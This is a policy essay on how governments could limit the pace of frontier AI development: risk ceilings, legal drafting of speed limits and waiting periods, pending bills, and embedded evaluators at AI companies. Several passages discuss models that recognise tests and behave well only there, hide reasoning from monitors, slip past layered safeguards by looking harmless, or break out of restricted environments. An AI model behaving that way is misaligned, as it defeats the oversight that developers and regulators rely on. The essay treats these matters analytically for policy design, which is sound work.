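"Sufficient safeguards" is vague, so AI Futures Project proposes a numerical risk limit. In its example, each company must keep the existential risk from its operations below 1% a month. The government would appoint several outside assessors, give them access similar to that of employees, and have each estimate the risk from every company over a specific future period. It would then take a weighted average of the estimates. The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody can learn from an irreversible catastrophe afterwards.

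Suppose three assessors with equal weights estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 2.6%. The average is 1.1%, so the company has to reduce its risk, even though two of the three put it at half the ceiling or less. If the most worried assessor lowered their estimate to 2%, the average would be 0.9% and the company could continue, so the company would concentrate its lobbying on that assessor.

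The government could also change the result by giving the third assessor a weight of 20% and the others 40% each, which lowers the original average to 0.8%. AI Futures Project proposes using the same weights for every company, so a government couldn't choose different weights for a company it disliked, but it could still choose weights that suited the whole industry. Using the middle estimate instead of the average would reduce any single assessor's influence, but it would also ignore a lone assessor who had noticed something the others missed.

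The total risk grows with the number of companies and with time. If each of k companies has a monthly risk r, and disasters at different companies are independent, then after n months

combined risk = 1 − (1 − r)^(k × n)

If three companies each run a 1% risk per month, the chance of getting through one month safely is 0.99^3, or about 97%. The chance of getting through 17 months is 0.99^51, or about 60%, so the combined risk is about 40%.

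| Months | One company at 1% a month | Three companies at 1% | Three companies at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 17% | 2% |
| 12 | 11% | 30% | 4% |
| 17 | 16% | 40% | 5% |
| 24 | 21% | 52% | 7% |
| 36 | 30% | 66% | 10% |

(If the same flaw always caused a disaster at all three companies in the same month, their combined risk at 1% would be the figure for one company.)

AI Futures Project chose 1% by working backwards from the example that Gan borrowed, in which careful regulation lowers the 18-month risk from 75% at full speed to 40%. A 75% risk spread evenly over three companies and 18 months is about 2.5% per company per month, so a 1% ceiling would cut the monthly risk by about three fifths.

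But companies might have to slow down to get below the ceiling. If the period grew from 18 months to 36 and every company stayed exactly at 1%, the total risk would be 66%, not much better than the 75% at full speed. To keep the total at 40% over 36 months, the government would have to lower the ceiling to about 0.47%. A monthly ceiling alone therefore doesn't limit the total risk, for the same reason that slow development isn't automatically safer. It would be better to set a limit on total risk for the whole period and base the monthly allowance on how much of that limit remained.

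Uneven risk causes a similar problem. AI Futures Project expects the early months to be safer than the late ones, and would therefore set the maximum above 1%. Suppose each company's risk is 0.5% a month for a year and 2.2% a month for the next five months. The total is again about 40%, but the law has to allow 2.2%. If the companies took that much risk in all 17 months, the total would be 68%. A maximum that started low and rose on a schedule would avoid this, but it would allow companies the most risk when their models were most capable.

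The law also has to define the disaster. AI Futures Project says that AI would probably take power in many small steps. If the law counted only a late step, such as the deaths of a billion people, governments might have lost the ability to intervene long before. An earlier step, such as a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's own data center, would be more useful but harder to agree on. Assessors would also have to estimate a different probability for each definition. Ideally, the group says, the law would set several ceilings on risk, for disasters ranging from smaller catastrophes to extinction.

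A regulator could use such a number without getting a fresh estimate every month, by asking assessors once how capable a model could become, with today's safeguards, before its risk exceeded the ceiling. If they said 175 on the invented index, that would be the capability threshold until safeguards improved. Companies would know in advance where they had to stop. However, the threshold would be no more reliable than the estimate behind it, and the problems of measuring capability would apply again.

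A 40% chance of permanently losing control isn't safe in any ordinary sense, and AI Futures Project doesn't claim it is. It calls its own ceiling "enormously high" and would relax it if China sped up. The ceiling reflects what the group thinks the United States could achieve alone. For people who reject risks of that size, this is an argument for an international agreement or a ban.

### Why aviation can use much smaller numbers

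The AI Futures Project compares its ceiling with the FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that could destroy an aircraft. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is about one in 73,000 per hour. That is nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, for a disaster far worse than a plane crash.

Engineers calculate an aircraft's failure rate from part failures they have seen, because testing one plane for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. Suppose a part fails once in 100,000 hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, it fails about 30 times a year, so engineers soon know its failure rate well. If the aircraft carries two such parts, needs only one of them, and the two fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 10 billion. After an accident, investigators can find out which assumption was wrong, and the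 next aircraft usually shares many parts with the last.

AI developers can't do the same calculation, because nobody has observed 30 failures of a superintelligence, and the next model may have abilities that no earlier one had. It is also doubtful that safeguards would fail independently. OpenAI organizes its protections in four layers. If each layer missed one dangerous action in ten, and the misses were independent, only one action in 10,000 would get past all four. But a model that had learned to make its behavior look harmless might get past several layers at once. If every action that got past one layer also got past the others, one dangerous action in ten would get through.

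A period without a disaster gives regulators little evidence about whether a risk estimate was right. Suppose one assessor puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% per company per month and another puts it at 0.1%. With three companies, the first estimate implies a 70% chance of a year without catastrophe, and the second implies 96%. After such a year, someone who initially trusted both equally should be only 58% confident in the lower estimate. METR's existing reviews don't show which estimate is right either, because, as AI Futures Project points out, they contain no numerical estimates of risk.

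The best substitute for aviation's failure data is probably a record of smaller failures, which is a good reason to require companies to disclose incidents. Under Anthropic's framework, a company would have 15 days to report, for example, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control that injured someone. It would have to report a model that deceived it to get around controls only if this happened outside a test designed to elicit such deception and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Requiring a higher risk of catastrophe is a mistake if the aim is to learn from near misses, since aviation regulators learn a lot from failures that hurt nobody.

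### How far anyone can verify safety today

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm, because safeguards would stop it, or because it wouldn't try. Tests can support the first argument well while models are weak, but the argument fails once models are capable of serious harm. The July attack showed that isolating a model isn't enough on its own to support the second argument, as OpenAI now acknowledges. The company has its strongest models try to break out of their restricted environments. This is a sensible test, but a stronger model might find a way out that these models missed.

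The argument that a model wouldn't try to cause harm depends on its behavior in tests, which models may recognize. If a model passed 30,000 tests without a failure, testers could normally say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than once in 10,000 tasks. But if it recognized 90% of the tests and behaved well in those regardless of what it would do elsewhere, only the other 3,000 would be evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Testers could then claim, with the same confidence, only a rate below one in 1,000, and they wouldn't know which tests to discard. Even the original rate would allow up to 100 failures a day in a model that carries out a million tasks a day.

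Developers also monitor models' written reasoning. OpenAI says a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. But according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman expects this monitoring to become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without showing it. Written reasoning with nothing suspicious in it would then be weaker evidence that nothing suspicious had happened.

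Training can also damage the record. If developers reward a model partly for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable. thezvi's list of problems from Anthropic's August risk report includes a good deal of reasoning exposed to such grading, and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. An assessor would have to trust the company's monitoring less because of these problems, though neither proves that Anthropic's models are dangerous.

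OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first capability threshold to focus on how well developers can monitor their models. Monitoring is the right place to start because nearly every other claim in a safety case depends on it. A careful assessor can probably still rule out some of the worst outcomes from today's models by showing what the models can't do. But for a model well beyond the current frontier, no existing method could distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of 0.1% or 5%.

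### Flexibility and pressure

Those who would make permission depend on safety, rather than set a speed limit, say that this rewards companies for reducing risk. Suppose a company could switch to a training method that is safer but ten times less efficient. Under a speed limit, the company would lose efficiency and gain nothing in return. Under a risk ceiling, switching might earn it permission to continue, and AI Futures Project expects companies to coordinate on such methods. Companies would also have a reason to pay for better monitoring and to decide in advance who may shut down a misbehaving model. If safety research went well, development could speed up without a change in the law, and people would have more time to use capable AI for further safety research.

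The same flexibility lets companies argue their way to approval. An assessor who wrongly stops a model costs the company a lot of money, and everyone notices. One who wrongly approves a model will usually seem to have been right, because even at a 5% monthly risk, most months pass without a disaster. Companies will also look for lenient assessors. Anthropic's framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, with their pay coming from a common fund. These are good ideas, but they don't help much if only a few organizations can do the work well and their staff move to and from the companies.

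Governments can also misuse the power to block models. Within days of Amodei's June essay, the White House used export controls to force Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. thezvi, in *AI #173*, reports that the administration objected to a way around Fable's safeguards, which he says amounted to asking the model to fix code. Older models could easily find the same weaknesses, and he thinks the repair the administration demanded was impossible. If he is right, the government blocked a model on weak evidence and set a condition nobody could meet. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New Models* notes that a recent executive order had asked only for voluntary access to models, so companies had little warning that they might need permission.

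AI Futures Project argues that a rule about computing power is harder to abuse in this way. A company could still bribe officials to overlook a violation, but investigators could prove the violation from the records, while nobody can easily prove that an assessor's estimate of 0.9% should have been 1.1%.

Two other weaknesses would remain even if the assessors were honest. A ceiling on next month's risk gives companies little reason to fund safety research that will take three years to produce results. Nor does it cover risks that a company creates for others, for example when a rival steals or copies its model and uses it less carefully. AI Futures Project also fears that a badly run approval process could replace cruder rules that are harder to game.

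Lawmakers could avoid that by keeping a crude rule as the default and letting companies earn exceptions. For example, a company with a convincing safety case might use a new model for research after 30 days, and a company with a weak case would wait the full 90. An assessor who gave in to pressure could shorten the wait by 60 days but couldn't remove it.

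## Turning a definition into a legal test

A judge has to rule on whether a company broke a speed limit and can't stop at an uncertain estimate, as METR could when it reported that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast but that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have been surprising. Companies must be able to know beforehand what the law forbids. A breach must consist of a fact that one side can prove, and the law must specify which side has to prove it and how convincingly. The law must also give someone the power to decide and let a court review the decision.

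### The highway without a number

Montana had no numerical speed limit from 1955 to 1974, and again from 1995. Drivers only had to keep to a speed that was reasonable and prudent, as KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit* recounts. On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour and gave him a ticket. The road was dry, there was almost no traffic, and Stanko's sports car was nearly new.

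In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court overturned Stanko's speeding conviction because the law was too vague. It required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions", and it listed conditions such as traffic, brakes and the view ahead without explaining how to weigh them. The officer thought 85 miles per hour was too fast but gave no opinion on what speed would have been acceptable. The state's attorney general couldn't name a lawful speed either, even for a new car on a clear day on a dry, quiet highway. About 190 officers patrolled the roads without specific guidelines, so a driver's guilt could depend on which officer was on duty. The court added that highway engineers normally calculate safe speeds from sight lines and stopping distances, then put up signs.

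A law against developing AI "faster than is safe" would have the same faults. Lawmakers could list the factors that matter, such as the state of safety research and the size of each step, but a company would still have to guess how a prosecutor would weigh them.

The case is more a warning than a binding precedent. It concerned a criminal offense under one state's constitution, and the court split 4–3. Justice Regnier's dissent started from a narrower test, in which the court considers, among other things, whether the law is reasonably clear when applied to what the defendant did. Under that test, a company moving at ten times its old speed would struggle to claim it had no warning. Since a 1982 decision about a shop that sold drug paraphernalia, the US Supreme Court has also tolerated more vagueness in laws that regulate businesses or carry only civil penalties, partly because a company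 can ask the regulator what a rule means.

The Montana court left the state free to punish drivers who actually endangered others. AI companies already face something similar in negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they comply with every AI regulation, and thezvi quotes him on this with approval. But a court can award damages only after the harm, which is too late for the disasters that worry supporters of pacing.

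The year after the decision, Montana adopted numerical speed limits. The Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* sets the maximum on an ordinary highway at 70 miles per hour by day and 65 by night, and still requires drivers to go slower when conditions require it. A number was enough to fix the law because Stanko agreed that he was doing 85, and every car has a speedometer. A similar law for AI companies would need both a number and a reliable way to measure how fast they are developing AI.

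### Drafting a limit on the rate

Suppose a bill contains the sentence "No developer may improve its models at more than twice the historical rate." The sentence includes a number, but almost every other word in it needs to be defined more precisely.

"Improve" could refer to a capability index, a time horizon or log-perplexity, and these measures have shown progress speeding up at different times. None of them includes the cost of running a model. A company that made its best model ten times cheaper to run could use ten times as many copies for research, for the same money, without raising its score on any of them.

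"Its models" should include those the company hasn't released, or the company could comply by keeping its progress secret. Lawmakers would also have to deal with takeovers. If a company whose best model scores 150 on the index buys a rival whose best model scores 160, it gains 10 points without doing any research.

"The historical rate" could be the company's own or the industry's. If it is the company's own, a lagging company that goes from 5 points a year to 11 breaks the law, a leading one that goes from 14 to 27 doesn't, and a new company has no historical rate. The simplest solution is to replace the multiple with a fixed number of points. Epoch AI puts recent progress at 14 points a year, so Congress could set the limit at 28 for every company at the frontier. People could argue about that figure while the bill was pending, but once it passed, courts wouldn't have to work out a historical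 rate.

The sentence covers improvement from any cause, and lawmakers should probably keep it that way. If the limit applied only to improvement caused by AI, the government would have to prove how fast the company would have moved without AI, using evidence that the company holds. The drawback of covering every cause is that a company could break the law simply by hiring more researchers or buying more chips.

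The sentence doesn't specify a period either. Suppose a company's best model improves by 14 points once a year. If the company finishes one model in early January and the next in late December, a few weeks early, it gains 28 points in that calendar year. That is the most the law allows, though the company has barely sped up. A two-year period with a limit of 56 points would leave more room, because the same company would gain at most 42. But it would take longer to detect a real acceleration. If steady progress jumped from 14 points a year to 56, the company would exceed the one-year limit after four months and the two-year limit after eight.

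Uncertainty in the scores also affects what each side can prove. The 90% interval for a single recent ECI score is about 6.5 points wide. If two scores are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the 90% interval for the gain between them extends about 4.6 points in each direction. The table gives the measured gain at which each side could prove its case under a limit of 28 points.

| How sure the court has to be | The government has to prove a breach | The company has to prove compliance |
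|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | More than 28 points | Less than 28 points |
| 75% | More than about 30 | Less than about 26 |
| 95% | More than about 33 | Less than about 23 |

In American civil cases, the side with the burden of proof usually has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Under that standard, the government would win with a measured gain of 29 points, though nearly two out of five such findings might be wrong if companies' true gains could be anything. In criminal cases, the government has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts don't translate that into a percentage, but it is surely at least as demanding as the last row of the table. A law that threatened executives with prison would therefore be hard to enforce if their company gained less than about 33 points.

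Lawmakers could put the burden of proof on the company because it has the models and the data. A company with a measured gain of 24 points would then be in breach at the 95% standard, even though its true gain was probably within the limit. That might be acceptable if the only consequence were a delay, but a fine would be harsh.

After all these choices, the sentence might read:

> No covered developer may raise the highest score among the models it has trained, released or not, by more than 28 points in any 12-month period. The agency must measure scores on the January 2027 edition of the index and must show that a breach more likely than not occurred.

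This version is much better than the original because companies would know the limit and the agency would know its task. The remaining disputes would be about the scores, such as whether the model performed at its full ability when the agency tested it, and whether the index still had enough hard questions to measure it.

### Why a speed limit looks backward

Unlike a driver, who can check the speedometer and brake, a developer can calculate its rate of progress only after it has trained a second model to compare with the first. The agency can then fine the company or order it to lock the model away, but it can't undo the training.

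The company also can't be sure beforehand that it will comply. Suppose it has gained 20 points in the past eight months and expects the model it is about to train to add 6 more by the end of the year. If such forecasts typically miss by about 3 points, the company has roughly a one-in-four chance of exceeding the 28-point limit. To reduce that chance to 5%, it would have to aim for a total of about 23. A cautious company would therefore follow a stricter limit than the one Congress wrote, while a reckless one would risk a violation.

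A forward-looking test must use something that people can know before or during training. A planned input, such as the number of training operations, is the most dependable choice, though it only roughly indicates capability. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires companies to report a large model within two weeks of learning that it will cross its threshold for training operations.

The test could instead use the company's own forecast, much as Anthropic's policy lets it act on what it expects. A court would struggle to punish a company for predicting 6 points when it got 10, since honest forecasts are often wrong. It could more easily punish a company for hiding internal results that pointed to 10. If the law made companies file a forecast before every large run, the agency would also learn which companies always guessed too low.

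The third choice is to test the model at intervals during training and stop when it reaches the limit. This comes closest to measuring the rate of development as it happens. It would work best for abilities that improve smoothly, and worst when the next stage of training adds a lot of ability at once.

### Drafting a 90-day wait

The same questions have simpler answers for the sentence "No developer may use a frontier model to develop another frontier model until 90 days after its training ends."

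| | Limit on the rate | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency measures | Capability | Days |
| Models it covers | The best model the company has trained | Every new frontier model |
| Baseline | A past rate, or a fixed number of points | None |
| Cause | How much AI contributed, if the law asks | Whether the model helped develop another |
| Period | One year or more | 90 days |
| Main evidence | Test scores with wide margins of error | Records of who used the model |
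| Can the company know in advance that it complies? | Only by forecasting | Largely, if it controls access |

The answers stay simple only if Congress defines a frontier model by something like the number of operations used to train it. A definition based on Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" would again require the index, the baseline and the margin of error.

The main dispute that remains is over what counts as using one model to develop another. Courts are better equipped for that question than for a question about the rate of progress, because it concerns what particular people and programs did on particular days. The clause can also make it easier. Instead of forbidding a purpose, lawmakers could forbid access:

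> For 90 days after saving a new version of a frontier model, a developer shall block every team, account and automated process on its register of capability research from accessing that version. It shall keep complete records of all use. If the records for any day are missing, a court shall presume that the developer broke this rule on that day.

Without the presumption, the company would benefit from losing its records. Somebody would still have to check the register, since a company could leave a team off it. Safety researchers who needed the model would also raise borderline cases every week. But an auditor could resolve most of these questions before the wait began, and the company could get an answer in writing.

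The clause also needs some tolerance for accidents. If a company's agents make 50 million requests during the wait and its software misdirects one in a million, the company breaks the rule 50 times without anyone intending to. A sensible clause would reserve serious penalties for companies that knowingly allow access or neglect their controls.

Those penalties have to be large. Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part in a federal evaluation program. At that minimum, ignoring a 90-day wait would cost $90 million, which a leading company might pay for a three-month head start.

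A required wait between models is therefore much easier to enforce than a limit on the rate, but it doesn't limit how much each model improves on the last.

### What existing law reaches

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act puts part of the burden of proof on the developer, who can try to show that the model still poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, lists the resulting duties as evaluating the model, testing it against attacks, reducing its risks, reporting incidents and keeping it secure.

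California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

None of these three laws limits the rate of frontier AI development. They attach duties to each model, so a company that finishes a frontier model every month has the same duties for each one as a company that takes a year. The faster company just has to file paperwork more often.

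They also do less about models that stay inside a company, where a speed rule would matter most. Huijts finds that internal research models and pre-market testing generally fall outside the AI Act, so a dangerous incident in a company's test environment may not be covered. He sees a similar gap in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large platforms and search engines but not internal models that aren't part of their services.

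Product-safety law traditionally applies once a company sells something, because customers used to be the people a product could hurt. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill follows this approach by forbidding companies to "deploy" an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce. A company that used a model only for its own research could argue that it had not deployed it.

SB 53 goes further than the AI Act here. A large developer must cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models in its framework, and must send summaries of its assessments of those risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. This tells the state something about internal models, but the law gives it no power to stop their use.

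SB 53 could still make a speed limit enforceable if a company adopted one in its own framework, because the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day hold into the framework it publishes under the law, California could penalize a breach. Anthropic could later remove the hold, as long as it published the change and its reasons. The risk of fines gives companies a good reason to keep ambitious promises in a separate document, and Anthropic has one.

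The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 has no legal force. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed it with President Trump. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, the accord did not rule out regulation but concentrated on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Voluntary testing is weak because developers can decline it. Mondaq reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute before release, and nothing required it to do so.

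### Bills before Congress

Several bills in Congress would apply to AI models during development, but none of those described here sets a maximum rate of progress. The most detailed is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would prohibit training, modifying or fine-tuning these systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The House and Senate versions are both in committee.

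This pause would be fairly easy to apply, because the company either trained a covered system or it didn't. It might even be too strict, since a ban on modifying a model, read literally, would stop a company from retraining it to remove a dangerous flaw.

The permanent ban in the same bill would be much harder to apply. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale match people across a broad range of tasks, while a defense lawyer could name many tasks at which they fail. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national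 emergency'* adds that regulators would have to determine when improvement across many abilities becomes unacceptable. A court would examine the definition's wording closely, because reckless violations of some provisions would carry up to 20 years in prison.

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act comes closer to regulating speed. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) cites CNBC's report on a summary of the bill. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would also license training, and independent auditors inside each company would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorized system could face criminal penalties.

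The ban's effect depends on how the bill's final text defines recursive self-improvement. If the term means a model that builds its successor without human help, the ban may not apply to anything that exists. If it includes AI that writes most of the code for the next model, Anthropic would have to stop much of its current work on the day the law took effect. Because these readings differ so much, the bill would need its own version of the drafting exercise above.

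Two other bills would give the government tools that a speed limit might later need. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how much AI systems contribute to building later ones. Rep. Whitesides's office says federal evaluators could request companies' own figures, including estimates of how much work they complete without human review. The law would be modest but useful, because the government now depends on what companies choose to publish or what METR can persuade them to reveal.

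Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from one Democrat and one Republican, in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down, suspend or slow models that pose an unacceptable risk. To "slow" a model appears to mean limiting how much it can run, since companies would have to keep the technical ability to throttle it. This would restrict research done by a dangerous model, but it would not set a general pace for AI development.

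Amodei's 60 to 90 days is still the most specific speed limit proposed, but it isn't yet a bill. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump can veto what they pass, as McQue (2026) points out in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) nevertheless finds that compulsory risk rules for frontier developers have support in both parties. Republican Senator Ted Cruz hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

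### Numbers in the law or standards for an agency

Montana could write a speed limit of 70 miles per hour into its statute because roads and cars change slowly. At 14 points a year, the best ECI score would rise by 21 points in the 18 months Congress might take to pass a law, so any threshold in the original bill could be out of date before the president signed it. A waiting period would stay suitable for longer because it isn't tied to a rising score, but 90 days may be far too short if AI systems become able to do a year's research in a month.

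The alternative is to give an agency a goal and let it set the numbers. The House version of the superintelligence bill would have the new department's secretary adjust the 10^25 threshold every year. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* describes an "adaptable and rolling threshold" that only the secretary could set and update. This would keep the law current but also give companies more grounds to sue.

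Congress may not delegate its lawmaking power to an agency without guidance, although the Supreme Court has rarely enforced this strictly. In 2001 it allowed a statute that told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality limits at the level "requisite to protect the public health". An instruction to set waiting periods long enough to protect public safety would probably survive under the same reasoning. An agency that relied on an older, general law to limit the pace of AI development would be more vulnerable to challenge, because since 2022 the Court has demanded clear authorization for decisions of great economic importance. Since 2024, judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute merely because the statute is ambiguous. If Congress wants the agency to define "frontier model", the law should expressly give it that power.

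The other main ground for challenging a decision is that it was arbitrary. An agency has to consider the relevant evidence, explain its choice and treat similar cases alike. If it lengthens one company's wait from 90 days to 150 because of a worrying test result, it has to explain why the result justified 60 more days and why another company with a similar result got no extension. The science may not support such an exact number, but the agency can still show that it took the evidence seriously. The administration's forced shutdown of two Claude models in June illustrates why Amodei wants a defined procedure.

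Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thinks that Amodei's proposed powers to block training together come close to a license to train, because the agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if the risk was not imminent. Freedom Bunker reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, that Amodei has written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. The objection is unfair to the proposal for a defined procedure, but Le Pogam is right to worry about how officials would use their power. If they could extend the wait "where appropriate", a company would be as unsure of what the law allowed as Stanko was on Highway 200.

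Court review helps only if it is quick. If an agency extends a waiting period by 60 days and the lawsuit takes six months, the extension ends before the judge rules. If the judge suspends the extension while the case is pending, the company can use the model for research, and a later ruling for the agency comes too late to prevent that. A law could give the court 30 days to decide, keep the extension in force until then, and let judges review trade secrets in private.

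Montana's current law suggests a way to combine numbers with judgment. Congress could set the ordinary wait at 90 days and let the agency extend it to at most 180, but only after publishing specific findings, such as evidence that the model sabotaged its tests. Companies would always know the minimum and maximum wait. An expiry date after two or three years would force Congress to revisit these numbers if they stopped making sense.

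### Who sets the test

States may write their own tests, and companies would have to pass all of them. Companies could manage different waiting periods. If California required 60 days and New York 90, a developer subject to both laws would wait 90. Limits on the rate of development would be harder to combine because each state could choose its own index, baseline and standard of proof. A company might then be within one state's limit and over another's on the same day.

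This is a reasonable argument for a single federal test of speed, but not for a weak one. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. thezvi agrees, and for frontier models would let Congress override state rules only on the specific things a federal law already covers. A federal waiting period could then replace state waiting periods but leave California's reporting rules in place. In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to block state rules without replacing them with federal law, which would have left nobody to set a test.

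## Agreements between rival companies and countries, and how they would be checked

Rival companies or governments could adopt most of these rules by agreement, without waiting for a legislature. Each would depend on competitors it has little reason to trust, so it would want a way to check their compliance. Checking is easiest inside a single company, where an outsider can read the records, and hardest between the United States and China.

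### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside testers often examined only the finished model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, explains why this is too late. By then the company has already used the model internally, and the tests don't show how well the company's own procedures work, for example whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. The July attack on Hugging Face began well before there was a final version to test.

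In September, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic so they could report incidents and assess both the training process and the finished models. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* quotes Altman's reply that "we will do the same".

Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but the evaluators have little power by comparison. A bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisors, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change. Their reports are normally confidential, because the agency can act without public pressure. Evaluators are at an AI company only because it invited them, and they can publish their findings but can't order the company to do anything.

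Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

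Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. The written terms are clearly better than those of METR's earlier study of acceleration, in which Anthropic could redact anything non-public. But Anthropic says it has commercially sensitive information about computing and training, and outsiders would need that information to check a finding about speed.

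Only METR has this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic says that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio isn't yet free to publish, and Accenture's independence is doubtful. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

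OpenAI's program is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks.

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
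- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its work. Depending on the task, the evaluators can see saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

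The evaluators' access to people is more restricted. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

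Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He is right, because four months of access to selected systems is neither lasting nor like the access an employee has. Giving evaluators full access is difficult for companies, since information they regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. But an evaluator who can't see that information can't confirm that a company is keeping an agreement about it.

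### Which rules an evaluator could check

Evaluators with the access Amodei promised could check some of the proposed rules much better than others.

| Rule | What an evaluator could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | When training ended, and who used the model | Whether a particular task helped build the successor |
| Cap on a training run | The number of chips and the dates of the run | Whether the company also trained on machines the evaluator doesn't know about |
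| Minimum share for customers | How much computing each account used | Whether the customers are genuine |
| Limit on the rate of progress | Scores of unreleased models | The true rate, because of the margin of error |
| Safety case or risk ceiling | Whether the company ran the tests and monitoring it describes | Whether the monthly risk is 0.1% or 1% |

Anthropic's current exceptions could make some of these rules harder to check. If evaluators can't see customer data, for example, they would struggle to discover that a supposed customer was an outside firm producing training data for the company.

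Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their capacity keeping up with the volume of documents. That is probably true of a general audit, but checking compliance with a narrow rule requires much less reading. Suppose a company runs 100,000 research jobs during a 14-day hold, and one in 200 uses the new model illegally. If six evaluators each check ten randomly chosen jobs a day for ten working days, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

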